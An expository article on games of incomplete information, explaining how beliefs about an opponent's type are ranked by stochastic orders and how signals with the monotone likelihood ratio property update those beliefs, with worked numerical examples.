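# How beliefs about stronger opponents change play: likelihood ratios, stochastic orders and games of incomplete information

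## What does it mean to expect a stronger opponent?

In a game of incomplete information, players make strategic choices without knowing everything that matters about one another. A firm sets its price without knowing a competitor's production costs. A bidder does not know how badly the others want the painting, and a government in a dispute does not know how long the other side would hold out. Each has to act on a belief about the hidden fact. Game theorists have studied such beliefs since the 1960s, and a recurring question across applications is whether a player who comes to think her opponents are stronger plays harder against them or eases off.

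A common answer is that a player who expects a stronger opponent plays harder, at least in games with strategic complements, where one side's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. *The Architecture of Illusion* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) studies people who overestimate how deeply their rivals reason. It claims that in these games, someone who takes her opponent to be smarter "will generally play a more aggressive action". Its examples are firms that compete on price and people who decide whether to adopt a new technology. The word "generally" matters, because whether the claim holds depends on what one means by a strong opponent and an aggressive action, and on several steps between the belief and the action, any of which can fail.

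### The Bayesian game

The standard model goes back to John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (1967). Players in his setting may be unsure about each other's payoffs, available strategies and knowledge. Harsanyi replaced this setting with a game that opens with a lottery, which fixes all the unknown quantities. Every player knows the lottery's odds but learns only part of the result. The new game has complete information and a chance move at the start, so the usual tools apply to it.

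*Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) sets out the modern form of a game of incomplete information. Each player has a type, which is a piece of private information such as cost, ability or resolve. A prior distribution (the odds of Harsanyi's lottery) generates the types. Each player has a set of possible actions and a payoff that depends on everybody's actions and possibly on everybody's types. Everything except the types actually drawn is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

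A strategy in such a game is a function that assigns an action to every type the player might have had. She knows her own type, but her strategy covers the others too because her opponent does not know it. To predict her action, he has to work out what she would do as each type.

After learning her own type, a player updates the prior to form her interim belief about the other players' types. Her best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given that belief and the others' strategies. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player best responds to the others' strategies.

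### Two rivals choosing effort

A small example makes this concrete. Two rivals each choose an effort $a_i$ of zero or more. Each has a type $t_i$ of 1, 2 or 3, and a higher type gets more out of every unit of effort. Player $i$'s payoff is

$$a_i(t_i + a_j/2) - a_i^2/2.$$

The first term is the return on her effort, at a rate that rises with her own type and with her rival's effort $a_j$. The second term is her cost. For example, if two shops are on the same street, one shop's advertising can bring more people to the street, which makes the other shop's advertising more effective.

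She has to choose before she sees $a_j$, so she puts her expectation in its place. A little more effort brings her $t_i + E[a_j]/2$ per unit and costs her $a_i$ per unit, and she stops where the two are equal:

$$a_i = t_i + E[a_j]/2.$$

Suppose the types are independent, with mean 2. Then a player learns nothing about her rival from her own type, so she expects the same effort from him whichever type she is. Averaged over her types, the formula gives her a mean effort of 2 plus half of his. Likewise, his mean effort is 2 plus half of hers, so both means must be 4. Therefore $E[a_j]/2$ is 2, and in equilibrium each player chooses her own type plus 2, which is an effort of 3, 4 or 5.

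### Complements, substitutes and spillovers

A player of type 2 who raises her effort from 3 to 4 gains nothing if her rival chooses 3, but gains 1 if the rival chooses 5. A game has strategic complements when, as here, higher actions by others always raise the gain from raising one's own action, and strategic substitutes when they always lower it. The example would have strategic substitutes if the plus sign inside the bracket of the payoff were a minus. For smooth payoffs, the test is the sign of the cross-derivative $\partial^2 u_i/\partial a_i \partial a_j$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. In the example it is $+1/2$.

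The terms "strategic complements" and "strategic substitutes" come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, who asked whether tougher play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability. The answer does not depend only on whether firms compete on price or quantity. Price competition with linear demand gives strategic complements, but so does quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, point out that whether team members' efforts are complements or substitutes depends on whether their skills are complements or substitutes.

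Complementarity is different from the effect of a rival's action on the *level* of a player's payoff, though the two are easily confused. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguish them, using the term positive spillovers when higher actions by others raise a player's payoff and negative spillovers when they lower it. The example has positive spillovers, since each unit of the rival's effort adds $a_i/2$ to her payoff. If we subtract $3a_j$ from that payoff, the rival's effort hurts her whenever her own effort is below 6. Her choice does not change, because she cannot affect the new term. Each player still chooses her type plus 2, but her payoff is on average 12 units lower.

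Both mixed cases occur in applied work. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) analyses an arms race in which the return to additional arms rises with the foe's armament, though presumably neither country welcomes the other's weapons. It also discusses an oil exploration game with the opposite pattern. A firm that drills early benefits its neighbour by providing free information, and the neighbour responds by delaying its own drilling.

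Potters and Suetens separated complementarity from spillovers in a laboratory experiment. Fixed pairs of subjects played a repeated game in four versions, which combined complements or substitutes with positive or negative spillovers. The equilibrium choice, the equilibrium payoff and the payoff from full cooperation were the same in all four. Subjects cooperated significantly more under complements. The subjects had no hidden types, so the result does not bear directly on beliefs about strength, but it suggests that complementarity affects behaviour in its own right. Potters and Suetens note that the two properties are somewhat related, because a rival's action that changes the gain from one's own action must also change one's payoff for at least some of one's own actions. Complementarity does not determine whether that change is positive or negative.

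Some papers confuse strategic complements with positive spillovers. The introduction to van Sloun (2025), *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, defines strategic complements by a player's utility rising when an opponent's choice rises, which is the definition of positive spillovers. This causes no problem in that paper, because its formal conditions use the cross-derivative. In other work, the difference has changed conclusions. Bulow and colleagues found that firms facing strategic complements underinvest in fixed costs, whereas earlier studies, which looked at the total profits of potential entrants, had stressed excess capacity.

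### What counts as aggressive

"Aggressive" has no fixed meaning in this literature. For Bulow and colleagues, a firm plays more aggressively when it sets a lower price or a larger quantity. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the word for higher actions in games of complements, but for undercutting in a guessing game where deeper reasoners name lower numbers. General results need a definition that keeps the same direction across markets, so here more aggressive play means a higher action in the order chosen for the game, whether that is more effort, a higher price or a higher bid. A firm that raises its price is therefore playing more aggressively, the opposite of Bulow and colleagues' usage.

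"Stronger" also needs a careful definition, because a higher type can be a weaker opponent. Van Sloun analyzes a market in which two firms set prices and each firm's type is its unit cost. A firm's best price rises with its own cost and with the price it expects from its rival. A high type therefore charges more, and a firm that expects to face a high type also raises its price. But a rival with high costs is a weak competitor. So when a firm cuts its price because it expects a stronger competitor, in formal terms it is choosing a lower action because it expects a lower type.

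The choice of order can also determine whether a game has complements. Milgrom and Roberts find that their arms race fits the theory if strategies are ranked by the stock of weapons held in each period, but not if they are ranked by new investment. In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) describe a standard way to turn a two-player game of substitutes into one of complements by reversing the scale of one player's actions. The theorems then apply, but a "higher" action now means more output for one firm and less for the other, so a theorem that both actions rise no longer implies that both firms compete harder. Vives and Vravosinos add that if one could pick the order after seeing the equilibria, most games would count as games of complements, which is why complementarity predicts little without further structure.

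### From a signal to an equilibrium

Asking how play changes when a player expects a stronger opponent is an exercise in comparative statics, the study of how an outcome varies with a parameter of the model. Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, gives the example of whether an income tax raises investment. One solves the model at two values of the parameter and compares the solutions. Here the parameter is a belief, which is harder to vary because beliefs are distributions and cannot simply be ranked from low to high as tax rates can.

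The difficulty does not appear in the example with two rivals, because the best response there depends on the rival's action only through its mean, $E[a_j]$. If the rival plays his type plus a constant, this mean is his expected type plus that constant. A player therefore exerts the same effort against a rival who is certainly of type 2 as against one who is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 3.

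That depends on the payoff being linear in the rival's effort. Suppose $a_j^2/8$ replaces $a_j/2$, and the rival still plays his type plus 2. A rival who is certainly of type 2 now adds 2 to her best effort, while one who is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 3 adds 2.125. If the odds shift to 51% for type 1 and 49% for type 3, the uncertain rival's mean type drops to 1.98, but he still adds about 2.105. She therefore tries harder against him than against the rival who is certainly of type 2, even though he is weaker on average. For payoffs in general, one has to rank whole distributions, and stochastic orders do this.

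Even when beliefs can be ranked, four steps separate what a player observes from what happens in equilibrium.

1. From a signal to a belief about types. The player observes something, perhaps a rival's past results, perhaps only her own type, and draws an inference. A higher signal has to move her belief towards higher types. When types are independent, her own type moves it nowhere.

2. From types to actions. She needs to know what the rival will do, and his type is only a clue to that. If higher types choose higher actions, the clue points the right way. If strong types coast, it does not: against a rival who plays 6 minus his type, raising his mean type from 2 to 2.5 lowers his expected effort from 4 to 3.5. Van Sloun notes that a player can hold a higher belief about types, and a higher belief about what each type would choose, and still not expect higher actions overall. Ebrahimi and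 colleagues need this link as well. Their theorem on total effort assumes that deeper reasoners choose higher actions, and they say themselves that the guessing game violates it.

3. From the rival's actions to her own best action. Here complements and substitutes part ways, since the same expectation of a hard-working rival raises her effort in one case and lowers it in the other.

4. From best responses to equilibrium. The rival may respond to her response. Suppose she comes to believe that his mean type is 2.5, while he goes on playing his type plus 2. She then expects an effort of 4.5 and plays her own type plus 2.25. If both players hold the higher belief about each other, and this is common knowledge, each plays her type plus 2.5. In this example the adjustments reinforce one another and lead to a single equilibrium, but other games have several. Yildiz takes a model in which people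 search for trading partners, draws a case with three equilibria, and raises the value of a match. Search effort goes up in the greatest equilibrium and stays at zero in the least. In the middle one, which is unstable, people search less than before.

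## When is one belief about an opponent higher than another?

*Stochastic Orders* (Shaked and Shanthikumar, 2007) catalogues many ways to rank distributions. Four of them matter here, and they differ in how strict a condition one belief must meet to rank higher than another.

Suppose an opponent's type $t$ is 1, 2 or 3, and let $p$ and $q$ be two beliefs about it. Under $p$, the probability of type $k$ is $p(k)$, and the probability of type $k$ or above is $\Pr_p(t\ge k)$.

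### First-order stochastic dominance

Belief $q$ first-order stochastically dominates $p$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_q(t\ge k)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_p(t\ge k)\quad\text{for every } k.$$

In words, $q$ dominates $p$ if, for every type, the opponent is at least as likely to be of that type or higher under $q$ as under $p$. Suppose $q=(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ and $p=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$. The chance of type 2 or above is 0.7 under $q$ and 0.6 under $p$, and the chance of type 3 is 0.4 under both, so $q$ dominates $p$. Moving probability 0.1 from type 1 to type 2 turns $p$ into $q$.

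Dominance is useful because of what it implies for expectations. Let $u(t)$ be any quantity that never falls as the opponent's type rises, such as his effort, or the square of his effort, when stronger types work harder. Then $q$ dominates $p$ exactly when every such $u$ has at least as high an expectation under $q$ as under $p$. With three types, the proof takes one line of algebra:

$$E_q[u]=u(1)+[u(2)-u(1)]\Pr\nolimits_q(t\ge 2)+[u(3)-u(2)]\Pr\nolimits_q(t\ge 3).$$

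Neither bracket is negative, so raising the chance of type $k$ or above, for every $k$, can only raise the total. For the converse, suppose every increasing function has a higher expectation under $q$. For any $k$, let $u$ be 0 below type $k$ and 1 from type $k$ upwards. The expectation of $u$ is the chance of type $k$ or above, so this chance is also higher under $q$.

Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, proves the result for arbitrary distributions by matching draws. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 serves as a percentile for both distributions. Under $p$, numbers up to 0.4 give type 1, those from 0.4 to 0.6 give type 2, and the rest give type 3. Under $q$, the first cutoff is 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the second is still 0.6. The same number therefore never gives a lower type under $q$ than under $p$, and between 0.3 and 0.4 it gives a higher one. Since $u$ is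 at least as high under $q$ at every draw, its average is too. The draws are matched only for the proof, and dominance does not mean that an opponent drawn from $q$ is sure to be at least as strong as one drawn from $p$. If we draw the two independently, the one from $p$ is stronger 30% of the time.

The theorem also explains the earlier puzzle of the rival who is certainly type 2 and the rival who is equally likely to be type 1 or type 3. The second rival is more likely to be type 3 but less likely to be at least type 2, so neither belief dominates the other. Some increasing functions therefore have a higher expectation under the first belief, and others under the second.

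### How news can reverse the ranking

The dominance ranking of two beliefs can reverse when the player learns more about the opponent. Suppose the opponent enters a competition that a type 1 would never enter. The player then rules out type 1 and uses Bayes' rule to scale up the probabilities of the other types. The chance of type 3 becomes $0.4/0.7\approx 0.57$ under $q$ and $0.4/0.6\approx 0.67$ under $p$, so $p$ now dominates $q$.

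This happens because $q$ shifts a probability of 0.1 from type 1 to type 2, compared with $p$. While type 1 is possible, the shift makes the opponent look stronger under $q$, but once type 1 is ruled out, it only makes type 3 less likely.

The reversal also changes who tries harder in the effort game with two rivals, where a player's best effort is her own type plus half the effort she expects from her rival. Suppose the rival keeps playing his type plus 2. Before the news, a player with belief $q$ adds 2.05 to her own type, and one with belief $p$ adds 2. After the news, the player with belief $q$ adds 2.29, and the one with belief $p$ adds 2.33. Knowing only that $q$ dominates $p$ is therefore not enough to predict which belief produces more effort after the news.

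### The likelihood ratio order

Belief $q$ is higher than $p$ in the likelihood ratio order if

$$q(k')\,p(k)\ \ge\ q(k)\,p(k')\quad\text{whenever } k'>k.$$

When $p$ gives every type a positive chance, this means that the ratio $q(k)/p(k)$ never falls as the type $k$ rises. Equivalently, for any two types, the odds of the higher type against the lower are at least as high under $q$ as under $p$.

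The two beliefs in the example fail this test because their ratios are 0.75, 1.5 and 1, which rise and then fall. The odds on type 3 against type 2 are 4 to 3 under $q$ and 2 to 1 under $p$, and these odds determine the updated belief once type 1 is ruled out. If we instead move the 0.1 of probability from type 1 to type 3, we get $(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.5)$. Its ratios to $p$ are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so it is higher than $p$ in the likelihood ratio order. Once type 1 is ruled out, it puts 0.71 on type 3, compared with 0.67 under $p$.

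One belief can dominate another, and seem obviously higher, without being higher in the likelihood ratio order. In one of a family of examples given by Sarver, a player first thinks the opponent is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2, and then comes to think the opponent is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 3. The second belief dominates the first, but learning that the opponent is not of type 3 would reverse the ranking, because the second belief would leave only type 1 while the first would still give type 2 an even chance.

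### The two hazard rate orders

Between dominance and the likelihood ratio order lie two others, which have their origin in the study of how long machines last. The hazard rate of a belief at type $k$ is

$$h(k)=\frac{\Pr(t=k)}{\Pr(t\ge k)},$$

the chance that the type is exactly $k$, given that it is at least $k$. For a machine, it is the chance of breaking down at age $k$ after surviving until then. High types correspond to long lives, so a higher belief has a *lower* hazard rate: $q$ is higher than $p$ in the hazard rate order if $h_q(k)\le h_p(k)$ for every $k$.

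The reverse hazard rate looks down from the top. It is the chance that the type is exactly $k$, given that it is at most $k$:

$$r(k)=\frac{\Pr(t=k)}{\Pr(t\le k)}.$$

A belief $q$ is higher than a belief $p$ in the reverse hazard rate order if $r_q(k)\ge r_p(k)$ for every $k$.

Each definition is equivalent to a condition that some ratio never falls as $k$ rises. Since $\Pr(t\ge k+1)=[1-h(k)]\Pr(t\ge k)$, the ratio for a hazard rate that is lower under $q$ than under $p$ at every type is $\Pr_q(t\ge k)/\Pr_p(t\ge k)$. Since $\Pr(t\le k-1)=[1-r(k)]\Pr(t\le k)$, the ratio for a reverse hazard rate that is higher under $q$ is $\Pr_q(t\le k)/\Pr_p(t\le k)$.

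Lynch, Mimmack and Proschan (1984), in *TP2 Orderings*, show what these conditions mean for a person who learns more about the type. Under the hazard rate order, one belief still dominates the other after she learns that the type is at least $m$, whatever $m$ is. Given that news, the chance of a type of $k$ or above is $\Pr(t\ge k)/\Pr(t\ge m)$. This chance is at least as high under $q$ as under the other belief, for all $k$ above $m$, exactly when the ratio of $\Pr(t\ge k)$ under $q$ to $\Pr(t\ge k)$ under the other belief is never lower than it is at $k=m$. Under the reverse hazard rate order, dominance survives learning that the type is at most $m$. This order comes up in auctions because a bidder who wins can infer that her rivals' types were not too high.

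| Order | $q$ is higher than $p$ when | Facts about the type that cannot reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First-order stochastic dominance | $\Pr_q(t\ge k)\ge\Pr_p(t\ge k)$ for every $k$ | None in general |
| Hazard rate | $\Pr_q(t\ge k)/\Pr_p(t\ge k)$ never falls in $k$ | It is at least $m$ |
| Reverse hazard rate | $\Pr_q(t\le k)/\Pr_p(t\le k)$ never falls in $k$ | It is at most $m$ |
| Likelihood ratio | $q(k)/p(k)$ never falls in $k$ | Any |

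In the running example, the ratios for the hazard rate order are 1, 1.17 and 1, so $q$ fails. The ratios for the reverse order are 0.75, 1 and 1, so $q$ passes. Learning that the opponent is not of type 3 would therefore still leave $q$ higher than $p$, with type 2 having probability 1/2 under $q$ and 1/3 under $p$.

### Which order implies which

The likelihood ratio order implies both hazard rate orders, and either of these implies dominance. To prove the first part, start from $q(k')\,p(k)\ge q(k)\,p(k')$, hold the lower type $k$ fixed, and add up over all $k'$ from $k$ upwards:

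$$\Pr\nolimits_q(t\ge k)\,p(k)\ \ge\ q(k)\Pr\nolimits_p(t\ge k).$$

Rearranged, this says that the hazard rate of $q$ is at most that of $p$. If we instead hold the higher type $k'$ fixed and add up over all $k$ from $k'$ downwards, we get

$$q(k')\Pr\nolimits_p(t\le k')\ \ge\ p(k')\Pr\nolimits_q(t\le k'),$$

which says that the reverse hazard rate of $q$ is at least that of $p$.

The second part follows from where the ratios start and end. The ratio $\Pr_q(t\ge k)/\Pr_p(t\ge k)$ starts at 1, because every type is at least the lowest one. If it never falls, it never goes below 1, so $q$ dominates $p$. Likewise, $\Pr_q(t\le k)/\Pr_p(t\le k)$ ends at 1, because every type is at most the highest one. If it never falls, it never exceeds 1, so $q$ again dominates $p$. Kochar (1999) states the chain that runs through the hazard rate order, and Sarver goes directly from the likelihood ratio order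 to dominance by doing both summations one after the other.

The converse of each implication is false. The running example satisfies the reverse hazard rate order but not the hazard rate order, while $p$ is higher than $(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.3)$ in the hazard rate order but not in the reverse one. With three types, the two hazard rate orders together imply the likelihood ratio order, but with four they do not. For example, $(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ is higher in both hazard rate orders than a belief that gives each of four types a chance of 0.25, so learning only a floor or only a ceiling on the type cannot reverse the ranking. But if the player learns that the type is 2 or 3, the chance of type 3 is 0.4 under the first belief and 0.5 under the second.

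### Dominance that survives any news

In 1980 Ward Whitt showed that the likelihood ratio order guarantees dominance after conditioning on any set of types, not just those above a floor or below a ceiling. Rüschendorf (1991), in *On Conditional Stochastic Ordering of Distributions*, restates the theorem and proves the converse in general. Whitt had proved the converse for continuous densities, but Rüschendorf found a gap in Whitt's argument for other cases.

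With finitely many types, both directions are short. Learning that the type lies in some set divides all the remaining chances in $q$ by one constant and those in $p$ by another. The ratio $q(k)/p(k)$ is therefore multiplied by the same number at every remaining type, so if it never fell before, it does not fall now, and dominance follows. For the converse, let the player learn that the opponent is one of just two types, $k$ and $k'$. Dominance then means that the higher type $k'$ has at least as large a share under $q$ as under $p$:

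$$\frac{q(k')}{q(k)+q(k')}\ \ge\ \frac{p(k')}{p(k)+p(k')}.$$

Multiplying out gives the definition of the likelihood ratio order. When types are continuous, any pair of types has probability zero, so the proof has to use small intervals around the two types. Sarver shows that for continuous, strictly positive densities, dominance on every interval is enough to imply the likelihood ratio order.

The guarantee also holds for evidence that doesn't rule out any type but is more likely from some types than from others. Bayes' rule multiplies the chance of each type by the likelihood of the evidence from that type. As long as these likelihoods are the same for both beliefs, they cancel from the ratio. This is the main reason to require the stronger order. Dominance is enough for a player to expect more effort under the higher belief if she acts on her current belief and her rival's effort rises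 with his type. But if she may learn more before she acts, only the likelihood ratio order ensures that the belief that started higher stays higher. The related monotone likelihood ratio property is a condition on signals rather than on a pair of beliefs.

### Beliefs that no order can rank

All four orders are partial and leave many pairs of beliefs unranked. If two beliefs over $n$ types are picked at random, with every possible belief equally likely, dominance ranks them one way or the other with probability $2/n$, and the likelihood ratio order does so with probability $2/n!$. The second probability follows because the $n$ likelihood ratios are equally likely to come in any of $n!$ orders, and this order ranks the beliefs only if the ratios steadily rise or steadily fall. With three types the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and with five they are 2/5 and 1/60.

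Beliefs in applied models can be ranked much more often than beliefs picked at random, because a modeller usually takes them from a single family, such as the uniform distributions between 0 and some upper limit. Sarver notes that raising this limit moves the belief up in the likelihood ratio order. But the ranking comes from the choice of family, and if a player's belief changes in some other way, the new belief may be neither higher nor lower than the old one.

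### Several opponents

With more than one opponent, a belief is a joint distribution over profiles, each of which lists one type for each opponent. One profile is higher than another if every opponent's type is at least as high in it. Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977), in *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, say that one belief dominates another if every bounded increasing function of the profile has at least as high an expectation under it. Equivalently, the dominant belief gives at least as high a probability to every upper set, which is a set that contains, along with any profile, every higher one. Draws from the two beliefs can still be matched, by a theorem of Volker Strassen, so that the profile drawn from the dominant belief is always at least as high as the other.

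Joint beliefs cannot be ranked one opponent at a time. Kunimoto and Yamashita (2018), in *Order on Types based on Monotone Comparative Statics*, illustrate this with a slightly altered version of an example from Kamae and colleagues. Two opponents can each be weak (0) or strong (1). Under the first belief, "matched", the profile is (0,0) or (1,1) with equal probability. Under the second, "split", it is (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability.

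Each opponent is strong with probability 1/2 under either belief. The probability that both are strong is 1/2 under the matched belief and 0 under the split belief. The probability that at least one is strong is 1/2 under the matched belief and 1 under the split belief, so neither belief dominates the other. A player whose return increases with the strength of the weaker opponent expects more under the matched belief, and one whose return increases with the strength of the stronger opponent expects more under the split belief. Raising each opponent's probability of being strong does not ensure dominance. If (1,0) and (0,1) each have probability 0.45 and (1,1) has probability 0.1, each opponent is strong with probability 0.55, compared with 0.5 under the matched belief, but the probability that both are strong is 0.1, compared with 0.5.

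Mosler and Scarsini (1991), in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*, point out that definitions which agree for a single variable can differ for several. With one opponent, comparing the chances of exceeding each threshold gives the same ranking as comparing the chances of staying at or below it. With two, the analogous tests can disagree. The matched belief ranks higher if we compare the chances that both opponents exceed their thresholds, but the split belief ranks higher if we compare the chances that both stay at or below them.

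Comparing beliefs about each opponent separately is sometimes enough. If a player's gain is linear in the sum of her opponents' efforts, only each opponent's expected effort matters, so how their types move together is irrelevant. Mosler and Scarsini study another case, in which both joint beliefs have the same copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the opponents' percentiles move together. One can then draw a single set of percentiles and convert it into types under each belief. If each opponent's own distribution is higher under one belief, each converted type is at least as high under that belief, which therefore dominates jointly. Independent types are a special case of a shared copula.

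The matched and split beliefs also show that beliefs ranked by dominance need not form a lattice, a set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. With a single opponent they do form one. To find the least belief that dominates two others, take the larger of the two chances of clearing each bar. With two opponents this can fail. Here is the argument, following Kunimoto and Yamashita:

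1. Two beliefs that dominate both the matched and the split one are "opponent 1 is strong for sure, opponent 2 with probability 1/2" and the same with the opponents swapped. A least upper bound would have to lie below both of these.
2. To dominate the matched belief, it must give (1,1) a chance of at least 1/2. To lie below the first of the two upper bounds, it can make opponent 2 strong with a chance of at most 1/2. So (1,1) gets exactly 1/2 and (0,1) gets nothing.
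3. By the same reasoning about opponent 1, (1,0) gets nothing either. The other half must fall on (0,0), which gives the matched belief again. But the matched belief does not dominate the split one, so no least upper bound exists.

This causes a practical problem, because the standard theory of games with complements requires each player's actions to form a lattice. To build such a game in which players report their beliefs, Kunimoto and Yamashita had to let players report numbers that do not add up as probabilities do.

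Conditioning is also harder with several opponents. Rüschendorf shows that requiring dominance after every possible piece of news is too strong a condition. Suppose a player learns that the profile is either (1,0) or (0,1). Neither profile is higher than the other, so one belief can dominate the other only if the odds between the two profiles are the same under both beliefs. With two opponents who each have three types, numbered 1 to 3, and every profile possible, the requirement forces the ratio of the two beliefs to be the same at all profiles except (1,1) and (3,3).

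A more workable condition comes from Samuel Karlin and Yosef Rinott. For any two profiles $x$ and $y$, let $x\wedge y$ take the lower of the two types for each opponent, and $x\vee y$ the higher. Belief $q$ is higher than $p$ in their order if

$$p(x)\,q(y)\ \le\ p(x\wedge y)\,q(x\vee y)\quad\text{for all } x,y.$$

With one opponent, this is the likelihood ratio order. Whitt (1982) established in *Multivariate monotone likelihood ratio and uniform conditional stochastic order* that, with several opponents, it guarantees dominance after only some kinds of news. The news must confine the profile to a set that contains $x\wedge y$ and $x\vee y$ whenever it contains $x$ and $y$. "Opponent 1 is strong" meets this requirement, but "at least one opponent is strong" fails it because it allows (1,0) and (0,1) while excluding (0,0).

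Oddly, a belief need not be at least as high as itself under this order. The split belief fails this test because the product of its chances of (0,0) and (1,1) is 0, which is less than 1/4, the product of its chances of (1,0) and (0,1). A belief passes only if high types of one opponent tend to go with high types of the others, a property that auction theorists call affiliation.

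## When does a higher signal point to a stronger opponent?

A player usually changes her belief about an opponent because she has observed something, such as a test score or the result of an earlier contest. Call this observation a signal, and let $f(s\mid t)$ be the probability of signal $s$ when the opponent's type is $t$. If her prior belief is $p$, Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior

$$p(t\mid s)=\frac{p(t)\,f(s\mid t)}{\sum_k p(k)\,f(s\mid k)}.$$

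Suppose the opponent has taken a test that types 1, 2 and 3 pass with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the player initially considers the three types equally likely. If he passes, her belief becomes (0.13, 0.33, 0.53). If he fails, it becomes (0.53, 0.33, 0.13). She therefore believes he is likely to be stronger after a pass than after a fail.

The general condition behind this is the monotone likelihood ratio property, or MLRP. Signals have it if

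$$f(s'\mid t')\,f(s\mid t)\ \ge\ f(s'\mid t)\,f(s\mid t')\quad\text{whenever } s'>s \text{ and } t'>t.$$

When all these probabilities are positive, this means that the ratio $f(s'\mid t)/f(s\mid t)$ never falls as the type rises. In the test, the ratio of passing to failing is 0.25 for type 1, 1 for type 2 and 4 for type 3. With only two signals, the MLRP requires only that higher types be at least as likely as lower types to produce the high signal.

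### Good news under every prior

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, asked when one signal is better news than another regardless of what the observer believed beforehand. He calls $s'$ more favourable than $s$ if, for every prior that leaves some doubt about the type, the posterior after $s'$ strictly dominates the posterior after $s$. He proves that this holds exactly when $f(s'\mid t)/f(s\mid t)$ strictly increases with $t$. A weak version, in which the ratio never falls and dominance need not be strict, has a short proof.

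Suppose first that the ratio never falls. Dividing one posterior by the other gives

$$\frac{p(t\mid s')}{p(t\mid s)}=\frac{\Pr(s)}{\Pr(s')}\cdot\frac{f(s'\mid t)}{f(s\mid t)}.$$

The prior cancels, and the first factor on the right is the same for every type. The ratio of the posteriors therefore never falls either, so the posterior after $s'$ is higher in the likelihood ratio order, which implies dominance.

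Now suppose the ratio falls between some type $t$ and a higher type $t'$, and take a prior that puts probability 1/2 on each. After any signal, the odds on $t'$ against $t$ equal the signal's likelihood under $t'$ divided by its likelihood under $t$. Since the ratio falls, these odds are lower after $s'$ than after $s$. The stronger type is therefore less likely after the higher signal than after the lower one, so the higher signal is not better news under every prior.

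The second half of the proof also shows where a higher signal can fail to point to a stronger opponent. Suppose the strongest opponents get careless on easy questions, so that types 1, 2 and 3 now pass with probability 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Under the even prior, a pass still points to a stronger opponent, since it raises the chance of type 2 or above from 0.67 to 0.87 and leaves the chance of type 3 at 0.33. But for a player who has already ruled out type 1 and thinks types 2 and 3 equally likely, a pass lowers the chance of type 3 from 0.5 to 0.38, while a fail raises it to 0.71. Two players who see the same pass can therefore revise their opinions of the opponent in opposite directions.

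A higher signal can point to a weaker opponent even when stronger types tend to produce higher signals. In an example of Milgrom's, a result is the sum of $t$, which lies between 0 and 0.9, and luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Raising $t$ raises the result whatever the luck, so the results of a higher type dominate those of a lower one. Yet a result of 0.9 is possible only if $t$ is 0.9, and a result of 1 only if $t$ is 0. Milgrom takes $t$ to be a worker's effort and the result to be a firm's profit, and uses the example to explain why the best contract may pay the worker less when the profit is higher.

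A signal can also be compared with no signal at all. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if every type is equally likely to produce it, and good news if its probability rises with the type. A pass on the first test is good news. A middling score on a longer test may be neither good nor bad news, because type 2 is the most likely to get it. It can still be better than every lower score and worse than every higher one, but whether it raises or lowers a player's opinion of her opponent depends on what she thought before.

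### Which signals have the property

Taking logarithms of the MLRP inequality gives

$$\ln f(s'\mid t')-\ln f(s\mid t')\ \ge\ \ln f(s'\mid t)-\ln f(s\mid t).$$

Moving to a higher signal therefore adds at least as much to $\ln f$ at a higher type as at a lower one. Economists call this pattern increasing differences, and call $f$ log-supermodular when $\ln f$ has it. The MLRP is thus the same condition as log-supermodularity in $s$ and $t$. For smooth positive densities, it holds exactly when $\partial^2 \ln f/\partial s\,\partial t$ is never negative. The test for strategic complements has the same form, but uses the cross-derivative of a payoff with respect to two players' actions.

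Multiplying $f(s\mid t)$ by a prior $p(t)$ adds $\ln p(t)$ to its logarithm, which doesn't change the differences above because it depends only on $t$. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out, the property is therefore symmetric in signals and types: if higher types make high signals relatively more likely, higher signals make high types relatively more likely. The property also holds for several signals together if they are independent given the type, because their likelihoods multiply and so their logarithms add. For example, if an opponent passes two independent versions of the first test, an even prior becomes (0.04, 0.27, 0.69).

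Many standard families have the MLRP. Milgrom's list includes the normal, exponential and Poisson distributions and the uniform distribution between 0 and $t$. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal, does not have it. In the table, $t'$ is a higher type than $t$, and $c$ is a factor that does not depend on the signal.

| Distribution of the signal $s$ | $f(s\mid t')/f(s\mid t)$ | As $s$ rises, the ratio |
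|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean $t$ and variance $\sigma^2$ | $c\,e^{(t'-t)s/\sigma^2}$ | rises |
| Binomial: wins in $n$ games, each won with probability $t$ | $c\left[\dfrac{t'(1-t)}{t(1-t')}\right]^s$ | rises |
| Poisson with mean $t$ | $c\,(t'/t)^s$ | rises |
| Cauchy centred on $t$ | $\dfrac{1+(s-t)^2}{1+(s-t')^2}$ | falls, rises, then falls again |

The normal and Cauchy rows both describe a signal that equals the type plus independent noise. For such signals, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a sufficient condition that works for any prior, which is that the density of the noise is log-concave, meaning that the slope of its logarithm never rises. The normal density meets this condition because its logarithm is a parabola that opens downwards, but the Cauchy density does not, because its logarithm flattens out in the tails.

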